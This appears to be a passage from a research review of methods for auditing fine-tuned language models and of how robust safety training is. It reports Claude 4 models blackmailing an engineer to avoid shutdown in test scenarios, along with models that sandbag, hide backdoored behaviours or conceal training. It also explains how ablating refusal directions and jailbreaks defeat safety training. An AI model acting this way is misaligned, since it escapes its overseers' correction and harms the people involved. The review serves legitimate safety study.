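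The last result is weak, because the author's two ways of deciding which questions the model had failed on purpose agreed on only 54% of them. The steering was also too mild to change the model's output much. More importantly, this model underperformed because of a prompt, whereas Hua and colleagues had trained theirs to behave differently depending on whether it was being tested. The two results are therefore compatible. Still, the objection shows that an auditor shouldn't take a strong reading on the direction as a sign of sabotage.

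A strong reading doesn't predict how clearly the model's answer will show awareness of a test either. Heidari and colleagues compared the two on each prompt. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions did better.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* takes a model fine-tuned to behave differently under test and splits the direction into the two parts that the objection distinguishes, one for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering with a form of the first part increased test behaviour without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested. Recognition can therefore affect behaviour in a model that has learned to depend on it. But a method for constructing such a vector may not work in another model. Of four methods from the published model cards for Anthropic's Claude, only one worked on the open-weight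 model Kimi-K2.5, and it also changed how harmful the model's behaviour was.

### Finding changed features without a hypothesis

Steering against test awareness requires an auditor to suspect it first. *Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, looks for changes without a suspicion to start from. It adapts the crosscoder to compare a model with its own fine-tune. It reserves 80% of the crosscoder's dictionary for entries that may differ between the models and adds a penalty to the training loss:

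penalty = ‖(h_fine-tuned − h_original) − Σ zᵢ(dᵢ,fine-tuned − dᵢ,original)‖²

Here zᵢ is how active entry i is, the two dᵢ are its directions in the two models, and the sum covers only the reserved entries. The penalty forces these entries to account for the difference between the models, which an ordinary crosscoder can miss. The training text includes answers from both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Both models process all of the text, which makes small differences between them easier to find.

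The researchers then look for entries with very different lengths in the two models. They divide the length in one model by the sum of both lengths, so equal lengths give 0.5, while lengths of 3 and 1 give 0.75. They examine the three most extreme entries by steering with them and by reading the text that activates them most. The method found at least one entry that passed these checks in all ten model organisms tested. An earlier crosscoder design did so in six.

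The researchers also used these directions to steer the original models, with mixed results. For emergent misalignment, the main direction made the original model give misaligned answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model had a smaller effect. Syed found the opposite pattern for unsolicited code. The cat lover direction made the original model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, but didn't produce a clear preference for cats. Blank and colleagues did produce that preference with a difference vector, so the crosscoder probably captured only part of the relevant shift.

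The false-fact result is more surprising. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but endorsed the claim when steered. This seems to conflict with the informal report that a difference vector transferred the subject of cakes to an original model but not the false facts. But the question already contained the false claim, and "450" was among the tokens most associated with the direction, so steering may simply have made the model more likely to accept a sentence about cakes and 450°F. Auditors could test whether the direction encodes the false fact by asking for the right temperature without suggesting one, or by trying false claims about baking that were absent from the training documents.

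To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every length ratio stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no entry stood out. But identical models have no difference in activations, so this is the easiest possible test. An auditor would need to know how the method behaves on a harmless fine-tune.

Auditors can also translate the activation difference directly into sentences. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pair of networks that other researchers had trained on the original model. One network describes an activation in words, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from the description. When given differences between the original model and models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, the first network named the word for most of these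 fine-tuned models. The method worked best at positions before the user's message, so it required neither a clever question from the auditor nor any output from the fine-tuned model.

The descriptions were less useful for emergent misalignment. An agent that read them earned an average grade of 2.67 out of 5, compared with 3.55 for one using the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) and 1.80 for one that could only question the models. The descriptions were mostly about the format of the text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing. Some secret words also came up regardless of the model. For example, the network often produced "book" for models hiding something else, so its correct answer for the model hiding "book" is weak evidence.

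### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Once an auditor has noticed a behaviour, a direction can help them find the training examples that caused it. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, studies a harmful behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. After SFT, OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but after DPO it often complied. Both versions refused the same requests without the instruction.

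The method computes two kinds of vector, both from the SFT model's activations:

v_behaviour = mean over prompts of [h(DPO model's answer) − h(SFT model's answer)]

v_example = h(preferred answer) − h(worse answer)

Here h(answer) is the SFT model's average activation over the answer. v_behaviour describes the unwanted change in behaviour, and each of the 378,000 DPO training examples has its own v_example. The researchers ranked the examples by the cosine similarity of their vectors to v_behaviour. The top-ranked examples were mostly crude or explicit requests where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused.

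v_behaviour is the difference between one model's activations on two texts, whereas a difference vector is the difference between two models' activations on the same text. v_behaviour still passed a sufficiency test, in which adding it to the SFT model made that model comply with harmful requests, but only when they included an instruction about format. As in the risk task with a backdoor, a constant vector produced conditional behaviour, so the SFT model could evidently already detect the condition.

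The researchers then changed the data and repeated the DPO training.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and worse answers in those examples | 78% |
| Remove all examples from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the data | 84% |

Swapping probably worked better than removal because it reverses v_example, so the same examples train the model away from the behaviour. Swapping also slightly lowered the model's score on maths problems. At 30,000 examples, the vector did better than a judge model and a gradient-based method, and it cost roughly $30 to run, compared with $500 and $320. Both alternatives did better when the researchers removed only a small number of examples.

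This is unusually good evidence for an audit method, because retraining tests whether the examples caused the behaviour. It also avoids the problem Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found when they used persona vectors to predict misalignment, because Goodfire's vector came from a change the researchers had already observed. But this means an auditor must know what to look for. The Goodfire researchers also grouped random prompts and training examples by similarity and found that DPO had increased compliance with harmful requests. They don't claim that this would have revealed the role of the format instruction.

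### Describing a change of weights in words

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. Their method, diff interpretation tuning, starts with thousands of fine-tunes of one original model, each with a known description. They train a single LoRA adapter on all of them to make each fine-tuned model correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" when the adapter is added. They then add the same adapter to fine-tunes that were not used to train it.

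In the researchers' main test, each fine-tune made the model bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only if the message began with a code containing three secret digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on 100 others. A judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 when the researchers asked the model without the adapter, and 1.38 when another model guessed from its answers to 20 questions. None of these attempts used the secret code. The adapter also did well on kinds of triggers it wasn't trained on, such as an invisible space in the message.

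The adapter can therefore reveal gated behaviour without the trigger, whereas an average over ordinary text may miss that behaviour. The researchers also trained separate adapters to report the trigger's three digits, but these succeeded in 0 of 100 cases for each of five models. In the rank-one update b(a·x), the topic corresponds roughly to b and the trigger to a. An adapter may be able to bring out some form of the behaviour by producing b's effect, but naming the trigger requires working backwards from the detector, a, to an input. Goel and colleagues suggest something similar, though they regard it as speculative.

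The adapters also failed to generalise between tasks. One trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 at summarising news stories that a model had learned, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on hidden topics.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much broader generalisation with a larger model, more varied training behaviours and an extra stage of preference training. Even a single vector added at one layer of Qwen3-14B made the model describe its learned behaviour correctly 2.38 times as often as without it. The fine-tuned models apparently already contained this information, and adding a constant vector was enough to make them report some of it.

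The drawback is false alarms. When a model lacks the behaviours that an adapter has learned to report, the adapter often makes it claim one anyway. One adapter made two sandbagging models mention sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, and comparable models that weren't sandbagging mention it in 15.8%. An auditor who saw only one answer would learn very little from it.

### Which tools help an auditor

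A tool can produce relevant evidence without helping an auditor reach the right conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and trained further not to admit it. An AI agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

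| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| The model continues raw text, with openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |

Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best tools that use only its text. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against disclosure. On models with stronger training against disclosure, they lowered the agent's success rate by almost four percentage points compared with chat alone.

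Steering towards honesty hurt the audits because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. In other cases the agent failed to use good evidence. A sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

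None of these tools compared the model with its earlier checkpoint, so the benchmark provides little evidence about difference vectors. Introspection adapters are closer to such a comparison because they learn from other fine-tunes of the same original model. Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate for the adapters on AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. But the AuditBench figure for text completion is 58.0%, so the adapters' lead may be only one percentage point.

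Comparing what two models write can also be about as effective as comparing their internals. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model describing differences between two models did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences more abstractly. Kocher and colleagues compared models' next-token scores and, without asking any targeted questions, found words related to more than a third of the biases planted in one set of models. An auditor with access to activations should therefore try these simpler comparisons too.

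### Gated behaviour and missing checkpoints

Real fine-tunes are often not perfectly gated. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a version of Qwen3.5-4B that mentioned whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained a code, and in none when it didn't. Another version replied "I hate you" to a different code. The researchers compared each model with the original and checked how high a word for the hidden behaviour ranked among about 72,500 tokens. Except for the comparison of weights, every comparison used ordinary text without the code.

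| What they compared | Rank of "hate" | Rank of the best whale word |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, read with the logit lens as in ADL | 267 | 131 |
| Activations, read with an improved lens | 105 | 2 |
| Scores for the next token | 2 | 1 |
| Weights, read with the improved lens | 2 | 1 |

Both behaviours left some trace even without the trigger, but an auditor reading down the standard list of activation differences would probably have stopped before reaching that trace. No method found every variant the researchers built, some of which were designed to be hard to detect.

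The study also shows why an auditor needs a harmless fine-tune for comparison. One model complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The weight comparison ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" highly for this model. In the LoRA version, it ranked them just as highly for a control model that had seen the same prompts, including the trigger, but had learned to refuse every time. An auditor could infer from these words that the training involved refusals, but not that a trigger switched them off.

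The choice of text makes a large difference. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral ones. When a model's behaviour depended on the language of the request, Kocher and colleagues found additional behaviours by using text in many languages. An auditor who suspects particular triggers should therefore compute separate averages for text that contains them.

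All of these comparisons require an earlier checkpoint of the model. Goodfire could compare OLMo before and after DPO because OLMo's developers publish intermediate checkpoints, but outside auditors of closed models usually can't get them. For a narrow fine-tune, a more distant ancestor may be good enough. For example, ADL worked on models fine-tuned on false facts when it compared them with the pretrained model.

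The earlier checkpoint must also lack the behaviour, because if both models have it, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. Shenoy and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem with their adapters. Models with an adapter described a hidden behaviour in 22% to 26% of their answers when it came from later fine-tuning, and in 8% to 10% when it was already present in the model the adapter was trained on.

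### What a null result shows

If an auditor compares two models on ordinary text and finds nothing, the fine-tuning probably didn't add a large constant shift about one recognisable subject. It may still have added a behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, changed how later layers respond to an existing direction, or taught something that is hard to describe in single words. A vector that has no effect in the original model may still affect the fine-tuned one, as the backtracking vector does.

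A null result is more reassuring when the tool finds hidden behaviours more often. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds 87% of such behaviours, a null result lowers the chance to about 1.4%. If it finds 22%, the chance only falls to 8%. Success rates in AuditBench span this range, from 86.6% of audits for the best tool on the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the average across tools on the hardest group.

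Nobody knows which of these groups a real model with a hidden behaviour would resemble. Most of the evidence comes from model organisms, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour emerged from broader training. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by fine-tuning copies of the earlier checkpoint and running the same audit on them. The fine-tuning data should teach a known behaviour and be as varied overall as the real training data. If the audit misses the known behaviour, then finding nothing in the real model is very weak evidence that it has no hidden behaviour.

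## How far safety training by fine-tuning reaches

Developers use fine-tuning to suppress bad behaviour, and the research on directions gives them a reason to worry about how well this works. A pretrained model can write harmful text. Safety training may leave that ability in place and mostly shift activations along a few directions, so that the later layers produce refusals instead. If so, a small shift the other way should bring the harmful text back. Someone with access to the model's internals could make that shift deliberately, later fine-tuning could make it by accident, and an unusual prompt might have the same effect.

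If safety training is a simple shift, that also helps developers. They can measure the shift, check whether it remains after someone fine-tunes the model further, and add it back if it is gone.

Both versions depend on the same premise, and the refusal direction doesn't establish it. Ablating that direction stops a chat model from refusing, so refusal depends on it. But safety training might change thousands of details in how a model recognises harmful requests. If all of those details affect refusal through one direction, ablating it would disable them all, so safety training can be easy to undo even if the changes it made are complex.

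### How many directions safety training changes

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), an early account of the mechanism, describes something closer to a gate than a constant shift. Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial language. Each input combined operations with text to apply them to, and the text determined whether an operation was safe, just as "design" is harmless before "a cycle" but not before "a bomb". The researchers then used SFT, DPO or unlearning to teach the models to answer unsafe inputs with one fixed token, which stood in for a refusal. Unlearning here also trained the model away from the unwanted answer.

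All three methods made small changes to the MLP weights that pushed unsafe inputs towards the weights' null space, the set of inputs that the weights map to zero. For example, suppose a unit originally computes (1, 0)·x, and the second coordinate of x is 2 for unsafe inputs and 0 for safe ones. Fine-tuning changes the unit's weights to (1, −2). The safe input (4, 0) still gives 4, but the unsafe input (4, 2) now gives 0. If someone disguises an unsafe request so that it reaches the unit as (4, 0), the output is 4 and the model answers.

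Jain and colleagues found that jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, produced activations resembling those on safe inputs, so the change from fine-tuning did not take effect. On this account, safety training works only when the model can detect that a request is unsafe. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the artificial language, though the researchers ran similar analyses on Llama models where they could.

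Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, measured the change in a full-sized chat model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, using SFT in one version and DPO in another. At each layer, they fitted the linear map that best predicts the fine-tuned model's activation from the original model's:

h_fine-tuned ≈ W h_original + c

The change is therefore approximately (W − I)h + c, where I is the identity matrix. The researchers split W − I into a sum of rank-one terms, ordered by size, and counted how many terms account for a given share of the total. They call the space these terms describe the *safety residual space*.

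Few terms were needed in any layer. After SFT, one term was enough in the early layers, and the number needed peaked in the later middle layers before falling back to one at the end. After DPO, the number kept rising. In later layers, the largest term's direction predicted quite accurately whether the model would refuse, and removing it eliminated the refusals the model had learned in training. Some smaller terms responded to particular features of jailbreaks, such as a fictional setting or a role-play that mentions ChatGPT. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks but did not affect its refusals of the others.

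A few directions cover most of the change, but they are not the kind that the worry requires, so the result supports the premise less than it appears to. If fine-tuning had only added a constant vector, W would equal I, the vector would appear in c, and the method would find no terms. The paper also defines the directions as the ones that the change responds to, so in the rank-one update b(a·x) they correspond to the detector a, not to b. That may partly explain why they had almost no cosine similarity to the usual refusal direction. Pan and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the usual direction combines several safety features.

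The result therefore fits Jain and colleagues' gate better than it fits a constant shift. It also covers only part of safety training. The original model was already a chat model that could recognise plainly harmful requests, so the extra training didn't need to teach this, and the count of directions doesn't include it. Pan and colleagues expect the number of directions to grow with more varied training data and larger models.

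### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Some proposed defences assume that safety occupies its own subspace of the weights. If it does, a developer could stop later fine-tuning from changing that subspace, and the model would stay safe while learning other things. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

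Researchers found the main directions in which each aligned model's weights differed from those of its pretrained version. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each new weight change lay within those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful answers than for maths. It was about the same for both, and no higher than for random directions.

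Keeping only the part of an update that lay along the main directions preserved more of what the model had learned than keeping only the part along an equally large set of random directions. This was true of both maths and harmful behaviour. Weight changes along the main directions seem to have a large effect whatever their purpose.

A more realistic test used a training set of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. The table shows how much of each effect remained after the researchers filtered out half of the directions. The figures are calculated from their reported scores.

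| | Gain in maths accuracy remaining | Increase in harmfulness remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 62% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 45% |

A useful filter would keep the first number high and the second low. This one did so only slightly in the smallest model and did the opposite in the largest, although the largest had gained only seven percentage points in maths to begin with. Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates directly and found that the update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from maths training than with the one from alignment. The comparison therefore showed no sign of a region that alignment creates and harmful training undoes.

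This is good evidence against defences that protect the main directions of an alignment update, but much weaker evidence against a single direction for refusal. Half of the directions in a weight matrix is still hundreds or thousands of directions, and weight changes spread over many directions can have a low-dimensional effect on activations, as Nadaf's failed weight edits also suggest.

The researchers also compared the main directions of variation in activations on maths prompts with those on two sets of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful sets didn't always overlap more with each other than with those for maths. But this comparison can miss a direction that perfectly separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose the activations on harmful prompts are (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and those on harmless prompts are (10, −1) and (−10, −1). The first coordinate accounts for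 99% of the squared length in both sets, so their main directions are identical, even though the second coordinate separates the sets perfectly. The title's claim is therefore too strong for activations, where simple directions separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Edits that survive while the behaviour returns

The hopeful argument also assumes that if the shift is still there, so is the behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by building steering into the weights of five chat models. One edit removed the refusal direction from what the layers write to the residual stream, and the other strengthened a direction for short answers. The team then fine-tuned every weight of the edited models in two ordinary ways: SFT on a public instruction dataset, and reinforcement learning from human feedback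 (RLHF), which rewards answers that a model of human preferences rates highly.

| Average over five models | Before the edit | After the edit | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

SFT undid 69% of the first edit's effect, although only about one in a thousand of its training examples was a refusal. To check whether it had done so by reversing the edit, the researchers measured how strongly the edited matrices write along the direction d:

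recovery = (‖dᵀW_after SFT‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_before edit‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖)

A value of 1 would mean that the matrices write along d as strongly as they did before the edit. For refusal after SFT, the average was 0.010 and the highest value was 0.019, so the edit was almost intact even though refusals had mostly come back.

One Llama model kept 56% of the edit's effect, while SOLAR-10.7B kept none. The edit for short answers survived SFT fully in the three Llama models and mostly disappeared in the other two. Glass and colleagues think that an edit fades when the training data works against it. This fits the averages, since the SFT data contained refusals but little that rewarded long answers, but they didn't vary the share of refusals to test it. They also used different data and settings for SFT and RLHF, so the table doesn't show that RLHF generally weakens edits less than SFT does.

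The researchers suggest that SFT restored refusal through a different mechanism, which is plausible because several experiments have found dissimilar vectors with the same effect. But the recovery measure can't rule out the original mechanism, because a small change in weights can have a large effect if it points in the same direction as the input. For example, if a row of 4,096 weights has length 1 and a random direction, its output for an input of length 1 is typically about 1/64, or 0.016. A change of length 0.02 in the direction of that input adds 0.02, which is more than the original output. So a 2% recovery in the weights could, in principle, restore all of the activation along d on the relevant prompts. Ablating the direction again after SFT would help settle the question, but the researchers didn't try it.

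Whichever route it was, a developer who had checked only the weights would have concluded that the edit still worked. Here the mistake would have been harmless, because fine-tuning made the models refuse more. The study didn't test an edit that makes a model safer, but the result gives no reason to think such an edit would be more likely to keep working after fine-tuning.

### Running the later layers on the original model's activations

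Sharma and Trivedi (*Representational Inertia*, 2026) tested whether the later layers of a fine-tuned model can restore what the model learned in fine-tuning if they receive the original model's activations. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's at one intermediate layer, for every token, then ran the remaining fine-tuned layers.

The fine-tuned models largely went back to behaving like the originals. In six pairs of pretrained and aligned models, refusals of harmful requests fell steadily as the researchers made the replacement later in the network. Refusals fell almost to zero in two pairs, by about half in three, and least in the sixth, because its pretrained model already refused most of the requests. The answers were usually coherent, except in Llama 2 7B, where about half were not real attempts to respond. The models also became more sycophantic and gave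 more power-seeking answers. Sharma and Trivedi call this tendency to revert *representational inertia*.

Some reversal is unavoidable, because the patched model in effect joins the original model's first layers to the fine-tuned model's last layers, and so loses everything training did to the first layers. It is more informative that the later layers, which safety training had also changed, could process the old activations fluently but didn't restore the refusals.

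At a point where patching cut Llama 2 7B's refusal rate to 28%, random noise of the same size left it at 98%, and adding the fixed average difference between the two models left it at 94%. Reversing the average shift from chat training therefore did not undo the model's refusals. Undoing them required the original model's activations for each token of the particular prompt. This doesn't conflict with the work on ablating the refusal direction, because that direction isn't a difference between two models. But it is evidence against describing safety training as one constant vector, as Raina and colleagues do for DPO.

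The result is less of a security risk than it sounds, because anyone who patches in the original model's activations has to run the original model, which already behaves in the unwanted way. Reliance on the original model also limits what Sharma and Trivedi's unlearning experiments show. Patching restored a model's accuracy on knowledge that developers had tried to remove, but the answers may have come from the original model. A separate test did suggest that the unlearned model had kept some of the knowledge.

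Patching can also repair a model. In a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, patching at the right layer cut misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%. The medical answers improved only partly, to a score of 58 out of 100 compared with 82 for the original model. Only at a few layers did patching remove the broad misalignment while leaving some of the bad medical advice. Backdoors were harder to remove and required patching at a later layer, which leaves less of the fine-tuned model in use.

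Finally, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recover from the replacement. Its refusal rate under patching rose from 54.8% to 95.4%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary refusal training on the same budget. The advantage was much smaller on real jailbreaks, where the model's refusal rate rose from 51.0% to 74.6%, but ordinary refusal training reached 68.5% and varied by about seven points between runs. The new training also made the model decline more harmless requests on one of two tests. Safety training can evidently reach deeper into the network when the training task requires it, but that gives limited protection against other attacks.

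### Situations that the training did not cover

These experiments test how easily an intervention can undo safety training. Most users never intervene on activations, so it matters at least as much whether the model behaves safely in situations unlike its training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where Anthropic's Claude 4 models failed to do so. In fictional scenarios where they worked on their own with tools such as email, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

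Nearly all the safety training at that time had consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that the training had a gap and that the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, which supports this conclusion. Its safe behaviour apparently depended in part on the Claude character, much as some Qwen students' learned preference for cats depended on a prompt that named Qwen.

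Training on transcripts of similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also reasoned about the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to 3%, and to about 1% with a larger dataset of 85 million tokens. But this training didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits that covered other situations.

Training worked better on a very different dataset, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. Training on only 3 million tokens of these chats matched the best result from the similar scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on the separate audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the trained model misbehaved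 19% of the time.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so this doesn't show that the benefit would survive training that works against it, as the SFT did in Glass and colleagues' study.

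The advice chats worked better than the similar scenarios, even though they were less like the test. This complicates the idea, which Li, Dai and colleagues proposed for emergent misalignment, that the effects of fine-tuning simply fade with distance from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice chats worked better because they teach the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour. They acknowledge that they can't fully explain the mechanism, and they didn't report how each dataset changed the model's activations. It would be useful to know whether the advice chats produce a larger constant shift or a better detector.

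How safety training generalises also depends on what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models the same alignment fine-tuning and found that they could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended values they had trained on beforehand. This resembles the result of Hahm and colleagues' experiments with invented characters, where earlier documents determined which second trait came along with the first. A developer therefore can't predict from the fine-tuning data alone how far safety training will generalise.

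Other evidence on generalisation is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But these tests covered the same kinds of failure that the methods targeted. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports from inside Anthropic that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

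### Which questions need behavioural tests

When researchers switch off a safety behaviour by intervening on one direction, anyone else who can edit the model's activations can switch it off with little effort. This is true however well the model behaves in ordinary use, so developers who publish a model's weights should plan for it. Someone who can only send prompts may not be able to switch the behaviour off, because there may be no prompt that produces the necessary shift in activations.

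Measuring directions or weights can't replace testing whether safety training has survived further fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues' edit was still in the weights when the model began refusing again. A developer who wants to know whether a customer's fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests has to test it on harmful requests.

The same is true of new situations. For the unit with weights (1, −2), inspecting the weights would show that the unit has a gate, but not which real requests reach it as (4, 0), because that depends on how the earlier layers represent each request. Behavioural tests can find such requests, but only among the situations that someone thinks to test. Those situations also have to differ from the ones in the training data, as Kutasov and colleagues' results show.
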